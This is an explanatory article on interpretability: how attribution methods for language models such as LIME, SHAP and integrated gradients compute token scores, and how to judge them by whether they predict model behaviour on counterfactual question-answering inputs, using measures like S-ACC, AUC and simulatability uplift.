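# Turning attributions into predictions of language-model behaviour, and scoring attribution methods by those predictions

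## What does an attribution say, and why judge it by what it predicts?

In machine learning, an attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Researchers compute attributions because a neural network's calculation involves millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell why the model produced an output just by reading them. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative labels "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive. An attribution might give "superb" a score of 0.6, "thin" a score of −0.3, and every other word a score close to zero. Software usually shows these scores as a heat map, with stronger colours on the words that scored higher.

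This is a token attribution, which gives one score to each token (a word or a piece of a word). A span attribution scores phrases or whole sentences instead. Both look like explanations, and people use them to decide whether to trust a classifier or to look for faults in it. That use is justified only if the scores are related to how the model behaves. One way to test this is to use the attribution to predict what the model will do when the text changes, then change the text and check the prediction.

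### How the common methods compute scores

The simplest method is to delete a word, such as "superb", run the model again, and take the fall in the probability of "positive" as the word's score. If the probability rises, the score is negative. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this idea to words, phrases and the network's internal units. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that deleting one word at a time can underrate words that have the same effect. If a review calls the acting "superb and moving", either word may be enough for the model to predict "positive", so removing one changes little and both get low scores.

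*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of a sentence with random combinations of words removed, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the fitted weights are the words' scores. The paper applied LIME to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers.

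SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, fits a linear model of the same form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is that word's score. Lundberg and Lee chose the weighting of the copies so that each φᵢ is a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. It is the change in the output when word i is added, averaged over every order in which the words could be added one at a time. For text, a mask token usually replaces each missing word. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) gives one formula for both LIME and SHAP, in which only the weighting differs. LIME gives more weight to copies near the original, while SHAP gives the most weight to copies with nearly all or nearly none of the words left.

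*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients, which scores inputs using gradients instead of deleting them. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input value changes slightly. On its own it is a poor guide, because when a model already gives "positive" a probability near 1, small changes to the input barely affect the output. The method therefore starts from a baseline with no content (for text, a vector of zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way. The scores sum exactly to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline.

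De Cao and colleagues designed their method, DiffMask, to address a different concern about deletion. If a model must determine whether a string of digits has more 8s than 1s, a search for the smallest input that preserves the answer ends with a single 8, even though the model has to count both digits. DiffMask instead trains a small network to predict which tokens to mask from the model's internal states. The network learns to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. A token's score is the probability that it is left unmasked.

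All of these give each word a separate score. In reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a passage, much depends on how words act together. A pairwise attribution scores every pair of tokens, so it can distinguish a word that mattered through its link to the question from one that mattered through its link to another word in the passage. Single-word scores look the same in both cases. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, obtain pair scores by running a procedure like integrated gradients over the model's attention, the mechanism that passes information between token positions. Pairwise attributions are much larger, since an input of 200 tokens has 40,000 ordered pairs.

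### Faithful, or only convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for often confusing the two, and they give a case where this could cause serious harm. A judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation convinces the judge but is wrong about the model, they write, that may be the worst possible outcome.

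People cannot verify a heat map by judging whether it looks right, because they would already need to know which words the model relied on. Comparing the heat map with words that human annotators marked does not verify it either, because the annotations show which words a person would use, and heat maps are often meant to catch a model doing something no person would.

An attribution can also be useful even if its scores have nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would be swayed by the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result.

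Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a true account of the model's reasoning to compare an attribution with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes researchers still using proxies that rest on different assumptions and give results that vary across tasks and models. Predicting behaviour is one of those proxies, and its advantage is that each prediction can be checked against the model's actual output.

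### From a coloured word to a claim about change

Ye and colleagues give an example of a plausible attribution that misleads. A model correctly answered "yes" to a question about whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients and DiffMask both gave high scores to the two occurrences of "documentary" in the passage, where a reader would expect them. But when the researchers replaced one or both of these words with "romance", the model still answered "yes" every time. Their own pairwise attribution looked much less plausible, because it put its weight on links to the question and little on "documentary", but it better predicted the model's answers.

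Both heat maps may have been calculated correctly. The problem is that the reader goes from "this word scored high" to "if this word were different, the answer would be different". Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat maps as claims that some parts of the input are more relevant than others. Such a ranking doesn't specify how a particular edit to a word would affect the answer.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the toy example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first number, while Shapley values give each number half. Both are correct by their own definitions. Lowering the second number from 3 to 2 leaves the output at 1, but lowering it to 0 reduces the output to 0. A reader could not predict both results from either set of scores alone.

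In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attribution scores have meaning only relative to the choices behind a method, such as its baseline or how it represents a missing word. They also distinguish attribution from the effect of intervening on a feature. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If each heat map were a definite claim about the model, many of those claims would contradict each other.

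Highlights that only mark words or leave them unmarked are no better defined. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list claims that a person could reasonably infer from a highlight, and these lead to different expectations. If the marked text is sufficient for the decision, removing everything else should not change the answer. If it includes all the information behind the decision, editing the unmarked text should make no difference. If it merely supports the decision, almost any result of a particular edit would be consistent with the highlight.

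*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, offers a reason why readers so readily settle on the reading about change. On the classical account, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first, and people do seem to reason this way. In one experiment it describes, participants watched two balls collide while a device tracked their eyes. When asked what would have happened without the collision, they traced with their eyes the path a ball would have taken. Miller reads this as evidence that people judge causes by simulating their absence. People also want explanations so that they can build a picture of someone or something and use it for prediction and control.

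The designers of attribution methods share the reader's instinct to compare a cause with its absence. Sundararajan and colleagues justify their baseline by noting that people implicitly make this comparison when they blame a cause. But the method represents absence with a mask token or a vector of zeros, whereas the reader is more likely to have another word in mind.

Miller adds that people ask why one thing happened rather than a specific alternative, and a heat map often leaves out the alternative. In the review, "superb" could be replaced by "decent" or "dreadful", and a score of 0.6 doesn't show which replacement is meant. Miller considers showing causes to a person to be only attribution, which a lay user may be unable to turn into an explanation.

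### Predicting what the model will do

The remedy is to state the expectation openly and check it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability methods in general should produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For explanations, the corresponding property is simulatability, which is how well a person or system can predict the model's outputs when given an explanation.

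The idea goes back to two tasks for human subjects that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would need to change for the model to produce a different one.

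Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed both tasks. They noticed that an explanation of the test input can reveal the answer, since a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability. Their participants therefore studied 16 explained examples and then predicted the model's outputs on new inputs without explanations. For the counterfactual task, they gave participants an edited version of an input and asked what the model would output, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits.

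These are quite different tasks for the predictor, which is the person, rule or program that makes the prediction. For a new input, the predictor must generalise from explanations of other inputs. For an edited version of an input it has already seen, the predictor knows what the model did before and must work out whether the edit matters. Attributions are better suited to the second task because their scores concern a single input, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important near one input may not be important in general. For example, a high score for "superb" should help somewhat in predicting what the model does when "superb" is changed to "dull" in the same review, but it is little help with a review that never used the word.

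*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps this form. The predictor sees a passage, a question, the model's answer and an altered question about the same passage, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with an explanation of the original answer added. The uplift is how much the explanation improves the predictor's score, so the explanation gets no credit for what the predictor could have guessed without it.

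People can disagree about what an explanation implies for an altered input, even when the explanation is written in plain sentences. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes annotators who disagreed over the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought a model's explanation of an earlier answer was enough to predict its answer to this question, because the explanation indicated that such questions come down to comparing lifespans. Others disagreed because it gave no lifespan for either animal. The researchers had to impose a rule that annotators predict an output only if the explanation logically entails one. Such a rule is even more necessary for an attribution presented as coloured words, without sentences to interpret.

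A test of an attribution therefore has five parts, which the documentary case shows in order:

1. The attribution: scores for one original input, the base example. Here, both occurrences of "documentary" score high.
2. The linking heuristic: a rule that turns scores into a prediction. For instance, high scores on both words mean that the model is comparing them.
3. The prediction: replacing "documentary" with "romance" will change the answer in at least one counterfactual, that is, one altered version of the base example.
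4. The observed behaviour: the model answers "yes" to all of them.
5. The score: this prediction counts as a miss, and the share of correct predictions over many base examples becomes the method's result.

That result depends on both the attribution and the linking heuristic. The wrong prediction in the documentary case could mean that the scores misrepresent the model, or that the heuristic uses them as a measure of something the method doesn't compute.

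## How is an attribution turned into a checkable prediction?

Nobody can test a linking heuristic until someone writes it down as a calculation. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Evaluating Explanations for Reading Comprehension with Realistic Counterfactuals*, the first version of the paper that contains the documentary example, did this for three kinds of reading-comprehension question. Their procedure comes down to five steps:

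1. State a behavioural hypothesis about the base example, such as "the model is comparing the genres of the two films".
2. Write a few counterfactuals. These should be complete texts that the model could plausibly meet in use, not sentences with words cut out.
3. Run the model on the base example and the counterfactuals, and use its answers to decide whether the hypothesis holds. The result is a label, z, which is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't.
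4. Compute an attribution for the base example alone, and reduce it to a single number, the factor f.
5. Predict z = 1 if f is above a threshold and z = 0 if it is below, then compare this prediction with the true label.

The designer of the factor f knows what kind of edit will be made, but f uses neither the edited texts nor the model's answers to them, since using them would leave nothing to predict. Each base example yields one prediction, however many counterfactuals it has, so a test with 50 base examples and 200 inputs has only 50 predictions to score.

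To compute f, Ye and colleagues choose a set P of tokens that the hypothesis is about. For a token attribution, where sᵢ is the score of token i, they add up the scores in P:

f = Σ sᵢ, over all i in P

For a pairwise attribution, where sᵢⱼ is the score of the pair (i, j), they add up every pair that includes at least one token from P:

f = Σ sᵢⱼ, over all pairs with i in P or j in P

If P contains two tokens of a 200-token input, the token version of f adds two scores, while the pairwise version adds 796. Many of those pairs join a word in P to a comma or an article. If the hypothesis is that the model compares two words, one could use only the score of the pair that joins them, but the wider sum also covers the case where the model checks each word against the question.

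Different methods produce scores on different scales, so no single threshold suits them all. Ye and colleagues give each method the threshold that yields the most correct predictions. They had too few examples to train a predictor instead.

### Questions that compare two things

The first two tasks use HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. According to the researchers' code repository, *EvalQAExpl*, a ranking model first picks two paragraphs, and then a model built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, uses them to answer the question. The attributions concern only the answering model.

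Most yes/no questions in HotpotQA have the form "Are A and B both ___?" or "Are A and B of the same ___?". The hypothesis is that the model compares the property asked about, such as nationality or genre.

To build the counterfactuals, Ye and colleagues marked by hand the words in the passage that give this property for A and for B. They then filled the two places with every combination of two values, which makes four versions including the original. If A and B already had different properties, the researchers used those as the two values. For example, one question asks whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany, and in the passage Walter is German and Eyharts is French. In the other three versions, both men are German, both are French, or their nationalities are swapped. If A and B had the same property, the researchers picked a similar alternative as the second value,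 such as "English" for two American film-makers.

The label z is 1 if the model's answer changes in at least one counterfactual, and 0 if it stays the same in all three. P contains the property words in the passage, and a high f predicts z = 1.

The researchers went through 61 questions to get 50 usable sets, or 200 inputs. They skipped questions with no property word to replace. For example, one question asked whether Yangzhou and Jiangyan District are both coastal cities, but the passage doesn't state outright whether they are. The model changed its answer in 26 of the 50 sets.

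A label of 1 is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than a label of 0 is against it. A model that relied only on A's nationality could change its answer whenever that word changed, and so get z = 1 without comparing anything. But the correct answer is not the same for all four versions, so a model that compared the properties correctly could not get z = 0 by giving the same answer to all four.

### The two documentaries, worked through

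These are the four versions of the passage in the documentary example, with the two films called A and B, and the model's answers:

| Genre of film A | Genre of film B | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| documentary | documentary | yes | yes |
| romance | documentary | no | yes |
| documentary | romance | no | yes |
| romance | romance | no | yes |

The answer never changes, so z = 0. The model got the original question right without comparing the genres.

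Now suppose that integrated gradients gives a score of 0.30 to "documentary" in the description of film A and 0.25 in that of film B, and that the threshold for this method is 0.40. (These numbers are invented, as are all the other scores and thresholds used as illustrations in this section.) Then:

f = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55

This is above the threshold, so the heuristic predicts z = 1, which is wrong.

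For a pairwise attribution, suppose the pair of "documentary" tokens scores 0.02, the pairs that join them to "both" in the question score 0.04 and 0.03, and all other pairs that include either of them add up to 0.01. Then:

f = 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10

With this method's threshold of 0.25, the prediction is z = 0, which is correct. Any large scores for pairs within the question, or for pairs linking the question to the films' titles, do not count towards f.

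Token attributions do not always mislead in this way. In another comparison question from the same paper, both DiffMask and the researchers' pairwise method gave high scores to two people's nationalities, and replacing the nationalities did change the model's answer. One example therefore can't show whether a method is good, and Ye and colleagues compare methods over whole sets of questions.

### Questions that describe something indirectly

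HotpotQA also has bridge questions, which refer to something by a description that the reader must resolve before answering. One is about the seating capacity of the arena that was home to the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team. Ye and colleagues call the main body of such a question, which contains the question word, the primary part. In this example, the primary part is the question of how many people an arena can seat, and the secondary part is the clause about the Lewiston Maineiacs.

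A model can take a shortcut by ignoring the secondary part and looking for the capacity of any arena. This gives the right answer if the passage mentions only one arena. The hypothesis is that the model reasons correctly instead of taking this shortcut.

Two of the researchers each wrote one distracting sentence for every base example. Each sentence answers the main part of the question, but about something else, so the correct answer doesn't change. For the arena question, one sentence gave the seating capacity of the Tacoma Dome. With 50 base examples and two counterfactuals each, the test has 150 inputs. The label z is 0 if the model's answer changes with either sentence and 1 if it stays the same with both. The answer changed for 28 of the 50 base examples.

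The factor is the share of the question's importance that falls on its primary part. If P is the set of tokens in the primary part and Q the set of tokens in the whole question, then for a token attribution:

f = (Σ sᵢ over i in P) / (Σ sᵢ over i in Q)

For a pairwise attribution, both sums run over pairs with at least one token in the set. If the primary part scores 0.6 and the whole question 0.8, f is 0.75. A high f suggests that the model relies on the primary part alone and that a distracting sentence will probably fool it, so it predicts z = 0. The threshold therefore works in the opposite direction from the general rule in step 5.

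One of the paper's bridge questions asks what government position a certain woman held. The strongest link in the pairwise attribution was between "what government position" in the question and "United States Ambassador" in the passage. When the researchers added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model changed its answer to "United States secretary". In another case, the attribution gave weight to "American animated television" and "Teen Titans", which come from the later part of the question, and the model's answer did not change when sentences were added.

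The pairwise version of this factor counts in full, towards the importance of P, any link between a word in the primary part and a word in the secondary part. This raises f and so favours a prediction that the model takes the shortcut, even though such a link is evidence that the model combines the two.

### Questions with a decoy in the passage

The third task uses SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are stretches of text in a Wikipedia passage. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang published an adversarial version that adds to the passage a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Crowd workers paraphrased and filtered these sentences, leaving up to five valid ones for each question.

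The hypothesis here is that the model can resist such attacks. The label z is 1 only if the model gives the same answer under every attack. Ye and colleagues kept only base examples with more than three valid attacks, so that the label would reflect the model's behaviour more precisely. This left 276 base examples, with about 4.5 attacks each, and 1,506 inputs in total.

P consists of the proper nouns and numbers in the question, which software that labels parts of speech can find automatically. For "What Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50", these are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". The researchers reason that a model that uses all of these should keep its answer when a sentence about something else is added, so a high f predicts z = 1. In one case, their attribution showed that the model relied on "what typeface" and neglected the name "ABC", and an added sentence did change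 the answer.

The table sets the three tasks side by side.

| | Yes/no questions | Bridge questions | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model compares the two properties | The model does not take a shortcut through the primary part | The model resists added sentences |
| Factor | Importance of the property words | Primary part's share of the question's importance | Importance of the question's proper nouns and numbers |
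| z = 1 if | the answer changes at least once | the answer never changes | the answer never changes |
| A high f predicts | z = 1 | z = 0 | z = 1 |
| Base examples | 50 | 50 | 276 |
| Inputs | 200 | 150 | 1,506 |

A changed answer is a good sign in the yes/no task, where the correct answer also changes, but a bad sign in the other two tasks, where it stays the same. So a high score on a word does not always predict a changed answer. Someone has to work out which tokens matter, and in which direction, for each hypothesis.

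### Decisions hidden in the factor

The formulas for f leave several decisions to whoever applies them: which tokens belong in P, how to combine the pieces of a split word, whether to add or average, whether to keep minus signs, and whether to rescale the scores.

The choice of tokens depends on how a person thinks the model ought to reason. In the Super Bowl question, the rule for proper nouns and numbers leaves out "stadium", although a model that ignored this word could be misled by a sentence about another building in Florida. Choosing the highest-scoring tokens would avoid such judgements, but on current language models these are often not content words. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that high scores were concentrated on whitespace, delimiters and the statement of the question. An indentation token was among the top 5% of scores in 29.5%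 of its occurrences. Ye and colleagues fix P in advance, which keeps formatting tokens out of it, but a token-based f then omits those tokens' scores even if the model does rely on them.

Word pieces raise a smaller question that is easy to miss. *DePass* (2025), which introduces a newer attribution method, notes that a word's importance may be spread across its pieces. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, the paper on a software library for attributions, call the merging of scores "fundamental but often overlooked". They give the example of "Explanation", which might become "Expl" and "anation". Practice varies widely:

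- *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the scores of the pieces, so that the total over the sentence stays the same.
- *More Than Words* (2021) averages them.
- Sarti and colleagues, in a study of gender bias in translation from Turkish, use only the first token's score for occupations that take up several tokens.
- The source code of Inseq (2023), their library, by default merges a span of tokens by keeping the score with the largest absolute value, along with its sign.

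If "Expl" scores 0.30 and "anation" scores −0.40, the word's score is −0.10 if we add the two, −0.05 if we average them, 0.30 if we take the first piece's score, and −0.40 if we take the score with the largest absolute value.

The choice between adding and averaging also arises for whole words, and it can affect predictions because the number of tokens in P varies between base examples. If the number were fixed, the mean would be the sum divided by a constant, and an adjusted threshold would give the same predictions. One of the yes/no questions asks whether *Monsters, Inc.* and *Mary Poppins* are by the same company, and "Walt Disney" takes up at least two tokens each time it appears. In adversarial SQuAD, a question with many names gets a larger sum than a question with one name, even if each word matters equally. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*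 (2025) averages token scores when it combines them into scores for pairs of sentences, which keeps long sentences from scoring higher just because they are long. However, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend when it scored the worked examples in a prompt by their highest token score instead of the sum.

### Signs and scales

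Minus signs cause more trouble. They matter even before anyone computes f, because a gradient method produces many numbers for each token, one for each dimension of the vector that represents it in the model. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two common ways of reducing these numbers, u₁ to u_d, to one score:

mean = (u₁ + … + u_d) / d

L2 norm = √(u₁² + … + u_d²)

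If a token has attribution values of 0.5 and −0.5 across two dimensions, the values cancel and their mean is 0, which makes the token look irrelevant. Their norm is about 0.71, which makes the token look important but discards the direction.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters. They inserted artificial tokens into a training set so that a token's presence determined the correct label, and checked that the trained model followed this rule almost perfectly. They therefore knew which token should score highest. On short film reviews with BERT, a language model from 2018, gradients reduced by the norm ranked the right token first in 99% of cases, while gradients reduced by the mean did so in only 41% to 43%. The mean did better on Wikipedia comments with an LSTM, an older type of network, where it found the token in 59% of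 cases and the norm in 37%.

They also show a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradients reduced by the L2 norm and the lowest from LIME. A developer who wanted to know whether the model relied on actors' names would reach opposite conclusions from the two heat maps. A linking heuristic with "eastwood" as its only token in P would also give opposite results for the two maps.

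Cancellation still matters in current work. Positive and negative values can cancel when added up over many inputs, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which computes attributions between parts of a network instead of words, adds a variant that ignores signs. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* uses absolute scores to find the tokens that most often rank high, but signed scores to choose which changes to remove in an experiment.

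The bridge factor f is especially sensitive to the signs of the scores because it is a ratio. If the primary part of a question scores 0.30 and the secondary part −0.20, the whole question scores 0.10 and f is 3, although a share can't exceed 1. If the secondary part scores −0.35 instead, the whole question scores −0.05 and f drops to −6. This small change in one score moves both the example and its prediction from one end of the scale to the other.

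Dividing by a total is still useful because raw scores partly reflect how large the model's output is. With integrated gradients, for instance, the property words may get high scores when the output is far from its baseline value, even if they account for little of the difference. Suppose the property words score 0.55 out of a total of 1.00 in one base example and 0.70 out of 2.00 in another. Their raw sum is higher in the second example, but their share is higher in the first (55% against 35%).

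Attribution software differs in whether it normalises scores. DePass gives both raw scores, which add up to the model's output, and normalised ones for comparison with other methods. *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, divides the scores by their norm. The tutorial's model answers a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage, and each of these two outputs has its own attribution. The start attribution puts more weight on the question, and the end attribution puts more on the passage. Someone computing f for such a model has to pick one attribution or combine them.

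### How one decision reverses a prediction

The scores for the two documentaries show how much can depend on a single decision. The table adds two base examples, about film companies and nationalities, whose scores and thresholds are also invented. Each cell gives f and the resulting prediction.

| Property in question | Scores of the property tokens | Sum (threshold 0.40) | Mean (threshold 0.20) | Sum of absolute scores (threshold 0.80) |
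|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.55, z = 1 | 0.275, z = 1 | 0.55, z = 0 |
| Company | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70, z = 1 | 0.175, z = 0 | 0.70, z = 0 |
| Nationality | 0.60, −0.50 | 0.10, z = 0 | 0.05, z = 0 | 1.10, z = 1 |

Ignoring the signs changes the prediction for the documentaries from an incorrect z = 1 to a correct z = 0. The two "documentary" scores are both positive, so their sum stays at 0.55. The prediction changes because the nationality example moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, which shifts the threshold.

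Moving the threshold can't undo this. With signed sums, any threshold that gives z = 1 for the nationality example also gives z = 1 for the documentaries, while with absolute sums the reverse is true. Similarly, the company example ranks above the documentaries by its sum but below them by its mean.

For the yes/no hypothesis, the best factor would be the sum of the positive scores alone, if we assume for simplicity that replacing a word just removes its score from the model's support for its answer. In the nationality example, the two words score 0.60 and −0.50. Replacing both lowers the support by 0.10, which is the signed sum, but one of the counterfactuals replaces only the first word and lowers the support by 0.60. Since z is 1 if any counterfactual changes the answer, the signed sum is too low. The absolute sum of 1.10 is too high, because removing the score of −0.50 would strengthen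 the answer.

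## How is the prediction scored, and how far can the score be trusted?

Ye and colleagues give each attribution method two scores, S-ACC and S-AUC, where S stands for simulation. Both compare the factor f with the label z across a set of base examples. S-ACC is the share of correct predictions at the threshold that makes this share highest. S-AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen base example with z = 1 has a higher f than a randomly chosen one with z = 0, counting a tie as half.

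Suppose a test has six base examples. In the three where z = 1, f is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. In the three where z = 0, it is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows what happens as the threshold falls.

| Threshold | z = 1 examples above it | z = 0 examples above it | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
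| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| Below 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |

S-ACC is therefore 5/6, or 83%, and two quite different thresholds reach it. For S-AUC, pairing each z = 1 example with each z = 0 example gives nine pairs. The factor orders eight correctly and one incorrectly (0.3 against 0.5), so S-AUC is 8/9, or 89%. AUC stands for "area under the curve". Plotting the second column of the table against the third gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is also 8/9.

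An AUC of 50% means that f ranks the examples no better than chance, and one below 50% means that f tends to rank them in the wrong order. (For the bridge questions, where a high f predicts z = 0, one has to reverse f first.) AUC depends on the whole ranking, while S-ACC depends only on the accuracy at the best threshold. If the example at 0.3 dropped to 0.15, S-AUC would fall to 7/9 but S-ACC would stay at 5/6. Neither score changes if every f doubles, which helps when comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. But someone who wants a yes-or-no prediction about a particular model needs a threshold, and AUC doesn't measure how often that prediction will be wrong.

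### Choosing the threshold after seeing the answers

S-ACC overstates accuracy because its threshold is set using the same examples it is scored on. On the yes/no questions, Ye and colleagues also tried using the model's confidence in its original answer as the factor, with no attribution. This reached an S-ACC of 64.0%, or 32 correct out of 50, compared with 26 for always predicting the more common label. But its AUC was 49.8%, which is chance level, because ranking by confidence did well at one threshold and worse than chance at others.

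Results like this are easy to get by luck. If 50 base examples, 26 with z = 1 and 24 with z = 0, are put in random order, the best cut of the list gives about 29 correct predictions on average, or 58%. In about 15% of orders it gives 32 or more. An S-ACC on this task should therefore be compared with 58%, not with the 52% that comes from always predicting the more common label. The 72% that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all reached is still well above chance, since fewer than 1% of random orders do as well.

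AUC avoids this problem, but it is noisy too. With 26 examples of one label and 24 of the other, a factor unrelated to z gives an AUC between about 34% and 66% in 95% of tests. So an AUC of 49.8% is no evidence that confidence predicts the model's behaviour here, but it doesn't rule out a weak relationship.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of examples and score it on another. When examples are scarce, cross-validation does this repeatedly. With 50 examples, it can choose the threshold on 40, score it on the other 10, and repeat until every example has been held out once. In the six-example test, if we leave out the example at 0.5, the best threshold for the other five lies between 0.2 and 0.3, which gets the omitted example wrong. If we leave out the example at 0.3, the best threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which also gets the omitted example wrong. The held-out accuracy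 is therefore at most 4/6 instead of 5/6.

The same goes for any other choice made after seeing the results, such as whether to add or average the scores in P or whether to keep minus signs. Trying four versions of f and reporting the best one inflates the score, just as trying every threshold does.

### Uplift, and what a percentage point is worth

A person or a language model can predict without a threshold and often guess well without any explanation. The usual score is therefore the uplift, the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it.

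If the model being explained answers in free text, scoring also needs a rule for what counts as a correct prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses two. Exact match gives a point only if the predicted answer is the same as the model's answer after minor tidying, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the model answers "British engineer Arthur Woolf" and the predictor says "Arthur Woolf", exact match gives 0. All of the predicted words are in the model's answer (precision 1), but they cover only half of it (recall 0.5), so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

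Uplift is a net figure, so it can be near zero even when an explanation changes many predictions. The same paper tested explanations of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 1,204 pairs of questions. Telling the predictor which sentence had the highest attribution score raised exact matches by 16.9 percentage points, with 265 predictions going from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong. Telling it the highest-scoring token instead lowered exact matches by only 0.3 points, but this corrected 58 predictions and spoiled 62.

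Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the uplift by the largest uplift that was possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (with − without) / (1 − without)

A gain of 1 means that the explanation removed every error, 0 means that it made no difference, and a negative value means that it misled the predictor. The argument for dividing is that a predictor who is already right 96% of the time can't improve by more than four points, however good the explanation. The cost is that a percentage point is worth more at some baselines than at others:

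| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Uplift | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 4 points | 0.08 |
| 80% | 84% | 4 points | 0.20 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point | 0.50 |
| 98% | 97% | −1 point | −0.50 |

The normalised gain divides the uplift by the gap between the baseline and 100%, which magnifies noise as well as signal when that gap is small. An uncertainty of one percentage point in the uplift becomes an uncertainty of 0.02 in the normalised gain at a baseline of 50%, 0.05 at 80% and 0.50 at 98%. At 100% the normalised gain is undefined. Mayne and colleagues warn that the variance grows as the denominator shrinks, and they average the accuracies before dividing so that a few extreme ratios can't dominate the result.

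Normalising can also reverse a comparison. In their experiment on 18 chat models, explanations by Gemini 3 Pro raised predictors' accuracy by 8.1 points and those by Gemini 3 Flash raised it by 7.8. But accuracy without an explanation was already higher for Flash (74.6%) than for Pro (71.6%), so Flash has the higher normalised gain, 0.31 against 0.28. Both orderings are correct, but readers can't tell from the normalised figure alone whether a higher score reflects a larger rise in accuracy or a higher starting point. A paper should therefore report accuracy both with and without explanations.

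The formula also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which is false if the model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated the highest achievable gain, which comes from always predicting the model's most frequent answer. This ceiling was 0.78 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were almost equal, at 0.36 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma, but Qwen's was 46% of its ceiling and Gemma's was 38%.

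Normalised gains still depend on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's score as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, which are normalised gains of 0.34 and 0.23. The predictor can even determine whether explanations help or hurt. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones, compared with the same predictors reading only the transcript. Because a gain depends on both the explanation and the predictor, it means little unless the predictor is named.

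### When the prediction is a probability

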